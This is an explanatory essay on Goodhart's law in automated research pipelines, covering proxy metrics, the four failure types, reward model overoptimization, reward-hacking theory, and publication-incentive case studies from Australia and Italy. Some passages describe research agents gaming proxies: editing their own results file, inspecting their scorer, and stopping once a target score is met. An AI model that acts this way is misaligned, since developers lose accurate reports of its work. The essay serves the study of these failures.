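# Goodhart effects when automated research optimizes proxies of research value

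## What research value is and why it is measured by proxies

Research agents are language-model systems that propose, run and report experiments with little human direction. Their developers have to decide which ideas an agent should pursue and which of its papers to keep. They want to base these decisions on research value, which is what a piece of research contributes to knowledge or practical use, but nobody can measure this directly from a finished paper. Developers therefore rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of research value, such as a citation count or a benchmark score. Universities, funders and journals have used such proxies to steer human scientists for decades, and they have run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

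### Why research value is hard to observe

Much of the value of research shows only long after publication. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, takes an example from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centered model, but at first it was less accurate and less consistent, and it overtook the older model only after further development. A referee comparing the two on accuracy at the time would have applied a sensible criterion and rejected the better idea.

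The same example shows how much the value of research depends on what other people do with it. If no later astronomer had taken up the sun-centered model, it would have remained a simpler and worse way to predict the planets. A dataset matters if other groups use it, and a negative result matters if it saves them from repeating a failed experiment. People have to judge a manuscript before they can see how others will use it.

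Value is also partly a matter of judgment. Scientists hold several standards at once, and these can conflict, as accuracy and simplicity did for Copernicus. Hullman argues that "scientific quality" combines several things, including correctness, strength of evidence and how far a result holds outside the setting of the study, and that an indicator can be informative about some of these and not others. In a worked example based on a statistical model of psychology studies, she asks what a reviewer gains from knowing that a result was statistically significant, or that an exact replication succeeded. Both facts improved decisions about whether the study had a strong signal relative to its noise, but not about whether the reported effect pointed in the right direction.

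Even for the narrower question of whether a claim is true, replication is less reliable than people tend to assume. A real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to show it consistently. If test data leaked into the training data, a false improvement can replicate every time, because each replication repeats the leak.

Decisions about research cannot wait for value to show, however, and careful reading is expensive. The machine learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews in its 2026 round, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. That is roughly four reviews per paper. Liu and colleagues model a reviewer who can either check a paper's claims or go by cheap signals of merit. The cheap route pays off for the reviewer when

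time saved per unit of workload × workload > private benefit of being accurate + any extra cost of the cheap route.

The left side grows with the workload, giving a conscientious reviewer more reason to take the shortcut. The model's inputs are illustrative, so we cannot use it to determine where any actual conference stands. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) draws on the sociology of auditing to add that institutions have a further motive, because officials who must account for their decisions find a formal indicator easier to defend than a judgment.

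### Citations, reviewer scores, benchmark gains and AI judges

Four proxies matter most for automated research, and they differ greatly in speed.

A **citation count** records how many later papers refer to a given paper, but not why they do so. A citation can express reliance, courtesy or disagreement. Citations also accumulate slowly. In The Gradient's *Goodhart's Law* (2019), Michael Fire describes an analysis of more than 120 million publications that he did with Carlos Guestrin. Over 72% of all papers had no citations after five years. Among papers with at least five references of their own, the share was 25%, which is probably the fairer figure for full research articles. Citation habits also vary widely between fields, and even between papers in the same subfield, so the same count can mean different things. A developer who wants to use citations to guide an agent must either wait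 for years or predict them. A reward model can make such predictions. Developers train it to predict a preference or outcome, then use its predictions as the training signal for another model.

**Reviewer scores** arrive within weeks or months. They record what a few experts thought of a paper on one reading, usually with separate marks for qualities such as soundness, presentation and contribution. Experts disagree a good deal. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, cite a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS measured how consistently its human reviewers judged submissions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 0.66, compared with about 0.5 for random decisions. The errors may also be systematic. Liu and colleagues point to a study that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found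 that highly novel proposals got lower scores.

A **benchmark gain** is the amount by which a new method beats earlier methods, called baselines, on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The score normally comes from a held-out set, which is data that researchers keep out of training so that performance on it estimates performance on new cases. A run may take minutes or days, and the score is available as soon as it ends. This speed makes hill-climbing possible, in which a researcher or an agent repeatedly changes a method and keeps the changes that raise the score. The gain measures performance on those tasks relative to those baselines. Hullman notes that a method can consistently beat its baselines because nobody tuned them properly.

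An **AI judge** is a language model that rates or compares ideas, papers or answers. It can return a verdict in minutes, and it needs no experiment to rate an idea. Yamada and colleagues built one that writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision, as a conference's area chair would. They tested it on ICLR papers whose acceptance decisions were already known. On papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 0.66, the same as human reviewers'.

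Despite that match, the human reviewers and the AI judge made different kinds of mistakes. The human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment accepted 17% of the papers that should have been rejected and rejected 52% of those that should have been accepted. The AI judge's rates were the reverse, 52% and 17%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different conferences and years, but a lenient judge is a poor filter for a system that can produce papers cheaply. Both sets of error rates are also measured against conference committees' decisions, so the AI judge is at best a good proxy for those decisions, which are themselves a proxy for research value.

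### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he made the remark that bears his name, and his memoir *Whither Now?* describes what led to it. Around 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held and variables such as interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone could control the money supply. It lifted the limits in 1971. Banks then competed hard for deposits, at times offering rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Broad money, the measure the Bank watched, rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of its discovery.

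Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart put much of it down to the change of rules. Similar relationships went wrong in most developed countries in those years, and he noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. A general policy error would not easily explain that pattern. In Britain, the relationship for a narrower definition of money held up well over the same period.

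Goodhart presented the observation at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year and credits his with the first reference to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart calls it a "jocular footnote" and finds it slightly odd to owe his public reputation to it.

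The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social programs. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Campbell's law is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what the children knew, and the teaching got worse. Distortion of the activity itself matters for research, because a bad target can change which questions scientists ask as well as how informative their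 citation counts are.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'*, about the spread of audits through British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* connects this sentence to her discussion of examination results. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's but also more absolute. Goodhart wrote that a regularity will "tend to" collapse, which leaves room for measures that decay slowly or only under heavy pressure. The difference is important for anyone choosing a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant add that people now use the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning has become unclear, and they distinguish several ways in which a measure can fail.

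### Where proxies enter an automated research pipeline

Most automated research systems propose an idea, run experiments, evaluate the results, write a paper and select what to keep, in roughly that order. The AI Scientist, described by Yamada and colleagues, covers all of these steps. A proxy can serve as a reward during training, a rule for choosing among candidates, or a rule for when to stop.

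Suppose an agent studying how to train small language models proposes showing the model short documents before long ones. A proxy may have influenced this proposal through the agent's own training. If developers rewarded the agent for high scores on practice research tasks, it will lean toward the kind of idea that scored well. *Scientist World* (2026), which builds practice tasks from published papers, forbids any score that measures how close the agent came to the paper's own result. Such a score would give the published method full marks and penalize an agent that found a better one.

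The AI Scientist then searches the literature and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work. Our idea passes because the search finds no close match. The proxy for novelty is how much an idea differs from the papers the search happened to find.

Next the agent writes code and runs experiments. The AI Scientist does this as a branching search in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which of them matter. Each later stage starts from the best-performing version from the stage before. Suppose the unmodified training method scores 61.0 on a held-out set and the agent tries 40 variants of document ordering. The agent keeps the best one, which scores 62.1, and drops the other 39, but some of that gain may be luck.

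The agent also needs a stopping rule. If the instruction is to continue until the gain over the baseline reaches one point, the agent stops at 62.1. It never checks whether the new ordering makes the model worse at long documents, because the benchmark contains only short questions and the agent has already met its target.

The agent then writes a paper, and an AI judge gives the first draft a 5 out of 10. The agent rewrites the introduction, adds a table and gets a 6, the threshold for submission, so it stops revising. Finally, the pipeline ranks this manuscript against 29 others by judge score and keeps the top three. When Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, people made this final selection, based on fit with the topic, working code and correct formatting.

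Perhaps the most useful fact about the imagined idea was that the benefit of ordering disappears in larger models. Other researchers could have learned something from this about how models learn, but no step in the pipeline checked for it.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes down the objective of such a pipeline as a single formula:

J = λ₁ · benchmark score + λ₂ · novelty score + λ₃ · paper score + λ₄ · review score − λ₅ · cost

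Each λ is a weight that sets how much its term counts. The formula is a simplification, since few real pipelines add everything up in one place, but it makes clear that research value is not one of the terms. Because the terms are added, gains in one can also make up for weakness in another. For example, when our agent rewrote its introduction, the paper and review scores could rise even though the experiment had not changed.

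How far a proxy's errors spread also depends on where the proxy is used. A bad selection rule spoils one batch of papers, and a person can go back to the rejected ones if the pipeline saved them. With a bad stopping rule, the missing experiments were never run, so there are no results to recover. A bad training reward changes the agent itself, which affects every later proposal.

### Why automation changes the problem

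Human researchers also pick their best result and write for their reviewers, but they do it slowly. Suppose a person takes four ideas a year from proposal to result, and one idea in 200 gets a high score by exploiting some flaw in the proxy. That person will find such an idea about once in 50 years. Twenty agents that each finish four short experiments a day will score 400 methods in five days, and on average two of them will exploit the flaw. If the pipeline keeps the highest scores, it will probably keep those two. Optimization pressure, meaning how hard a process searches for high values of the proxy, has increased greatly while the proxy has stayed the same. Papers that take little effort to produce also weaken the checks on them. In the model by Liu and colleagues, work aimed at acceptance adds to reviewers' workload, the workload pushes reviewers toward signals that take little effort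 to assess, and reliance on those signals increases the rewards for work aimed at acceptance. Under some conditions the model has two stable outcomes, one with exploratory research and careful review and one with neither, and a community can end up in either under the same rules.

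## Four ways a proxy fails when it is optimized

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is to keep whatever scores above a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures optimization can cause into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Real cases often mix several types, but the distinction matters because different types need different remedies. More careful measurement, for example, reduces regressional effects but does little to stop someone from deliberately manipulating a score.

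### Regressional: the winner was partly lucky

An imperfect proxy measures value with some error. A pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favors those with high value, but also those whose error happens to be positive, so the winner's score tends to overstate its value.

We can calculate by how much. Let V be the research value of a candidate, and let the proxy be U = V + X, where X is the error. Assume that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. To find the expected value of a candidate with a given score, look for a number b that makes the remainder V − bU uncorrelated with U:

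Cov(V − bU, U) = var(V) − b × (var(V) + var(X)) = 0

This gives b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)). Because V and U are jointly normal, a remainder that is uncorrelated with U is also independent of it. Knowing U then tells us nothing about the remainder, which averages zero, so

E[V | U] = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

Suppose value (V) and error have equal variance. The formula then predicts that a candidate's value is half its proxy score. In units of V's standard deviation, the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 10 normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 10 candidates has an expected proxy score of about 2.18 and an expected V of about 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.58 and 2.29.

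The score is twice the value in both cases, but selection still helps, since the longer search found a candidate worth more than twice as much as the shorter search did. With a perfect measure, the searches would have found candidates worth 1.54 among the 10 and 3.24 among the 1,000, so the noisy proxy achieves about 71% of the possible gain. Noisier proxies do worse. If the error has four times the variance of the value, the top-scoring candidate of 1,000 has an expected score of 7.25 and an expected value of only 1.45.

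Take the agent that tried 40 ways of ordering training documents and kept the one that raised its score from 61.0 to 62.1. Suppose the orderings make no difference on average, and that real differences and measurement noise contribute equally to the spread of scores. The expected real gain is then 0.55 points rather than 1.1, and the method should score about 61.55 on fresh data. (An agent that uses those scores to design its next attempts runs into further statistical problems.)

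Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact proxy, but it is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that we "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying each score by b. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the correction changes our expectations but not the ranking. If the agent ran one method once and another ten times, the correction shrinks the single run's score more and can reverse the order of the two methods.

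### Extremal: the relationship changes at high scores

The calculation above assumed that the proxy and the goal are related in the same way at every score. In an extremal failure, optimization pushes candidates into a region where that relationship is different.

This can happen because the proxy is a simplification that fits ordinary cases, as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve. It can also happen because something changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings no longer track wind damage in the usual way.

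Suppose developers train an AI judge on published papers and their review scores. These papers contain zero to ten ablations, and those with more tend to be better, so the judge learns to reward ablations. A research agent can run 200 ablations overnight and report them all, far more than any paper in the training data. The extra tables obscure the finding, but the judge's score keeps rising. Testing the judge on ordinary papers would not have revealed this problem.

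### When rare errors decide the outcome

Whether hard selection keeps helping depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results for light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which P(X > x) falls like 1/x² is heavy-tailed.

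If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, most likely one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. In U = V + X, if the error X is heavy-tailed and the value V has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extreme score U almost always comes from an extreme error. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the score threshold rises, the average value of the candidates above it falls back to the average of all candidates. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, because the search ends up no better than choosing at random.

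Suppose that, in addition to the normal error in the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 has a bug that enormously inflates its score. The bugs are unrelated to value, and their sizes vary so much that the candidate with the biggest bug always scores highest.

| Candidates tried | Expected value of the winner, normal error only | Expected value of the winner, with rare bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
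| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A team that tested its pipeline on 100 candidates would see little wrong with it. The same pipeline becomes worthless at 10,000.

Heavy-tailed value has the opposite effect. If a few ideas are worth far more than all the others, and the error is light-tailed, an extreme score probably belongs to one of those ideas. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail is thin enough, as the normal distribution's is, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of the selected candidates grows without bound as selection gets stronger. If both are heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier. For example, if the error's tail falls like 1/x² and the value's falls like 1/x⁴, extreme scores still come mostly from error.

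The online post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises going "full speed ahead" when errors are light-tailed and not optimizing too hard when they are heavy-tailed. For a research pipeline, that means finding out whether the errors are mostly small random variation between runs, or whether a bug or leaked test answers could occasionally produce an extremely high score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal is critical. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization does not help the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm.

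Developers often try to limit the effect of a proxy's errors by penalizing a model for diverging from the original model. They measure this with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. The penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the optimized model produces an output with a very high score t a fraction c/t of the time, its average score rises by about c, but the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows because the model behaves as before almost all the time.

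Capping the score prevents this extreme case but also makes the score insensitive to real differences between extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose capped rewards leave it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. A review scale that stops at 10 likewise limits how large an error can be, but it cannot distinguish a very good paper from one that opens a new field.

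The reassuring results for light-tailed errors also depend on the error being independent of value. Suppose reviewers score excellent and terrible papers accurately but score middling papers erratically, with errors that average zero. The highest scores will then go mostly to middling papers. Kwa and colleagues construct an example of this with normal distributions, where only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error. They say the average value of the selected candidates approaches zero as the selection threshold rises. Calculating the limit from the normal distributions gives one standard deviation instead, but either way the gain stays bounded however high the threshold goes.

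They also examined two open reward models, whose score distributions looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. They think independence probably fails in practice.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

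They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

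Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the answers are worse than those of the original model.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can translate distance into a number of candidates. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and disappears entirely at about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore applies fairly weak optimization pressure, because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, since each step starts where the previous one ended. It also uses more KL divergence for the same improvement,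 so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so gold scores took longer to decline. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

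The regressional formula cannot explain the fall in value, because it implies that expected value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues add that dependence between error and value is the likely cause, since the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. The features that wrongly raise an answer's proxy score may also make the answer worse.

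Later work has extended these curves more than it has overturned them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The 2022 study had also left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

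√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data cannot support any further real gain, and more optimization only risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by about 41%.

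Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For larger proxies, though, √log M fit better than log M.

Both studies use a large reward model as the ground truth. A developer who trained a proxy on citation data might see actual citations follow the same curve, but that curve would not show how far citations differ from research value.

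### Causal: changing the score without changing the value

A proxy can track a goal well until someone acts on the proxy. In a simple causal model, research value and topic popularity both increase citations, but popularity does not affect value. Useful papers get cited because other researchers build on them, and a crowded topic has more authors looking for papers to cite.

Among existing papers, citations and value are correlated because value is one cause of citations. A funder who picks the most cited papers will get better papers than average, along with some that are merely on popular topics. This is a regressional effect, in which popularity is the error in citations as a measure of value.

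Suppose a pipeline chooses its next topic to maximize citations. It moves from a quiet topic to a popular one, and its citations rise because of that popularity while the value of its work stays the same. If popularity is easier to change than value, nearly all of the increase in citations will come from popularity. The correlation in the old data was real, and the developers may have measured it accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures do not require uncertainty, because the intervention itself changes the relationship.

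The graph may be too pessimistic. A promising discovery could make a topic popular and also make further work on it more valuable, in which case moving to that topic would bring some benefit. We cannot determine from citation counts alone which graph is right, so a developer who optimizes them is relying on an untested causal assumption.

Interventions can also act at other points in the causal graph. If valuable work attracts press coverage, and press coverage attracts citations, a laboratory can raise its citations by buying publicity instead of doing valuable work. An agent that can edit its own results file can change the score directly. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils do better on two tests, but a score on one becomes a worse predictor of the score on the other, because the teacher has changed a cause that the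 two scores shared.

### Adversarial: the proxy is attacked by those it scores

In an adversarial failure, the people or systems being scored manipulate the proxy to serve their own goals. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites reporting from 2001 that some universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Researchers can similarly agree to cite one another's papers, which raises their citation counts without making the papers more useful.

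Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The authorities had taken the supply of cobras for granted, but the reward gave people a reason to increase it. Similarly, rewarding authors for citations gives them more reason to trade citations, which makes the counts less informative.

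Another version can occur without a reward. Suppose a funding agency's scoring happens to favor fashionable vocabulary. A laboratory that wants money for its preferred method can use fashionable terms in its proposals for that method and plain terms in its other proposals. The agency will then tend to fund the preferred method, although its scoring rule has nothing to do with the method.

Unlike random error, adversaries also adapt to corrections. If a journal stops counting citations between pairs of authors who cite each other, three authors can cite in a circle, so that no two of them cite each other.

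A research agent rewarded for its score during training may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. The warning is especially relevant to research agents, which write code and may be able to inspect the program that scores them.

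### Whether any proxy is safe to optimize

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by finding a proxy that is crude but never misleading. Skalse and colleagues ask when such a proxy exists. A policy, in their terms, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J_U(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J_V(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

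J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real outcome worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It proves that when every policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the proxy and the true reward apply different weights to the same frequencies. Except in these two cases, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not help, because such changes are still possible among them.

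The result is different when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, some unhackable proxy always exists that distinguishes between some policies without ranking them all exactly as the true reward does. An unhackable proxy that simplifies the true reward, meaning that it only treats some unequal policies as equal, exists only under further conditions. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, leaving things out is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included.

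This suggests a difference between selecting finished work and training an agent. A pipeline that selects among 30 manuscripts chooses from a finite list, and some imperfect score could be safe there, though we cannot tell from the theorem which one. If the same score were used as a training reward, it would have to be safe across every policy that training can reach.

The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable if some policy that scores low on the proxy would do enormous good, even when training is unlikely to find that policy. A hackable proxy could go wrong under optimization, but it will not necessarily do so.

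*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy is hackable only if fully optimizing it gives a worse true outcome than that policy. Picking a lucky winner from 1,000 candidates with normal error does not count as hacking, because the winner is still better than an average candidate. On the best-of-n curve, optimization counts as hacking only past d = α/β, where the gain has fallen to zero.

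## Publication and citation targets in Australia, Italy and China

Since the late 1980s, several governments have tied research money or academic careers to counts of papers and citations. Australia paid universities for each paper, Italy set citation thresholds for promotion, and Chinese universities gave authors cash. The rewarded number went up in all three countries, but it is much harder to show that the rule caused the increase or made research worse.

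### Australia: money for every paper

The Australian government gives each university a block grant. In the 1990s it set aside about 5% of this money for research and divided it by formula. At first the formula counted only the research income a university earned elsewhere. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and the government added publication counts to the formula in 1995. Butler (2004) calculates in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* that a journal article earned a university A$761 in 1996, A$1,089 in 2000 and A$3,307 in 2002. An article in *Nature* earned the same as one in any other peer-reviewed journal. The money went to the university, so researchers gained only if their employer passed it on.

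Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into quarters by how many citations their papers received. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
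| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least-cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler had good reasons to suspect the formula. It did not cover hospitals, government agencies or the national research organization CSIRO, and their output showed no similar turning point. Within the universities, the least-cited quarter grew fastest in eight of nine fields. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before.

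If the formula did cause the shift, this is a causal Goodhart effect. Good universities tend to publish a lot, but a university can also publish more by sending extra papers to undemanding journals, which makes the count less informative even if nobody cheats.

Some people read the same figures as good news, because Australia's share of papers in the most-cited journals had also risen. Butler replied that the formula was rewarding quantity, although the government had designed it to reward quality. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler had made the stronger claim that the impact of Australian research had declined. In a ranking of 11 wealthy countries by citation impact, Australia fell from sixth place in 1988 to tenth by 1993.

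The fall in Australia's citation impact began before publication counts affected funding, which makes it harder to attribute to the publication formula. The Bureau of Industry Economics' *Australian Science* (1996), using data up to 1994, found that Australia's citation impact relative to the world had fallen in 15 of 20 fields, with an abrupt downturn from the late 1980s. Denmark, Norway and Sweden had seen similar falls, and part of the pattern seemed to come from countries with weaker research systems catching up. Universities may have changed their behavior in anticipation of the formula, and Butler's 2003 paper attributed the fall to a wider culture of evaluation. Even so, the evidence for a shift toward less-cited journals is much better than the evidence that the formula reduced Australia's impact.

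van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of world output and the quality of its research after the reforms. If the funding system had any effect on quality, they argued, it was positive.

Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, asks how to explain the contradiction. The two sides may disagree partly because they stress different outcomes. Extra papers can go disproportionately to weak journals while a country's total impact rises, and Butler's table shows growth in every quartile of journals. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, a critical review of such studies, reports that several commentators thought the evidence could not support a causal claim in either direction. The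 effects of a funding rule have no clear starting date, because some universities anticipate the rule and others are slow to pass it on to their departments. Researchers also have to rule out the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

Weighting papers by quality is a sensible response to Butler's finding, but comparisons with other countries do not establish how much it helps. Spain paid researchers bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and Butler credits the scheme with raising Spain's international output. According to *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, a later study with a control group found that this attribution did not hold up. A study of Norway, which gives more credit for better publication outlets, reported no rise in low-impact papers like Australia's and concluded that Norway's model worked better, but *Counterintuitive effects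 of incentives?* disputes that conclusion.

In 1999 the Australian government proposed dropping publication counts, saying that they had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality". The universities' representative body objected and the government backed down. Institutions that do well on a proxy have a reason to defend it, regardless of what it measures. Publications nominally determined 10% of the main research fund, but they determined a larger share of the allocation at more than half the universities, and over 40% at one.

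### Italy: citation thresholds for promotion

Italy's rule applied directly to individuals. Critics had long accused Italian universities of favoring local candidates and personal connections, and a 2010 reform introduced a national qualification for anyone seeking an associate or full professorship. In the sciences and engineering, candidates generally had to pass two of three thresholds, for journal articles, citations and h-index (the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each). A committee of five then made the final decision.

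Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, point out that the citation indicators included self-citations. A researcher with nine papers cited more than ten times each and a tenth cited eight times could cite the tenth paper twice in new work, raising their h-index from 9 to 10 and their citation total by two. The thresholds were initially the medians for people already in the post, so widespread self-citation could eventually raise the thresholds for candidates who did not take part.

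*Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2018) covers 886 scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering used the citation thresholds. Applied economics used thresholds based only on publications, so it is a natural comparison group. Its self-citations did not rise significantly.

Among assistant professors in the other three fields, self-citations per article rose by 179% in managerial engineering, 73% in psychiatry and 33% in genetics. The managerial engineers started from a low level, so their increase was only 0.85 self-citations per article, compared with 1.88 in psychiatry. *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (2019) reports that the growth was concentrated among junior scientists and those with fewer citations, who had the most to gain.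 Full professors in managerial engineering also increased their self-citations, by 43%. They had no further promotion to seek, but the national rules also set thresholds for selection committee members.

This is stronger evidence than the Australian before-and-after comparison. All four fields went through the same reform and economic conditions, and self-citation rose only where citations counted. However, there was only one comparison field, and economists may have responded differently for other reasons.

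Counting self-citations misses researchers who agree to cite each other. Baccini and colleagues therefore looked for the combined effect on the whole country. They defined a country's inwardness as

I = 100 × S / C,

where C is the number of citations to the country's papers and S is the number that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. Citation trading between Italians raises S even if no one cites their own work.

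The relevant sign is an unusual change in inwardness. A high value is not suspicious in itself, because large countries produce more of the literature and therefore cite themselves more. International collaboration can also raise inwardness. If an Italian and a French researcher write a paper together, a later citation by scientists from either country counts as a self-citation for that country, and a citation by a new Italian-French team counts as one for both.

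Baccini and colleagues compared Italy with the other G10 countries, a group of eleven wealthy economies, from 2000 to 2016. Inwardness rose slowly in all of them, and their ranking hardly changed, except for Italy's position. Italy started at 20.6%, and its trend changed after the new rules. The study reports that Italy ended with the highest inwardness in the group and the lowest rate of international collaboration. Because that rate was so low, collaboration is unlikely to explain Italy's increase.

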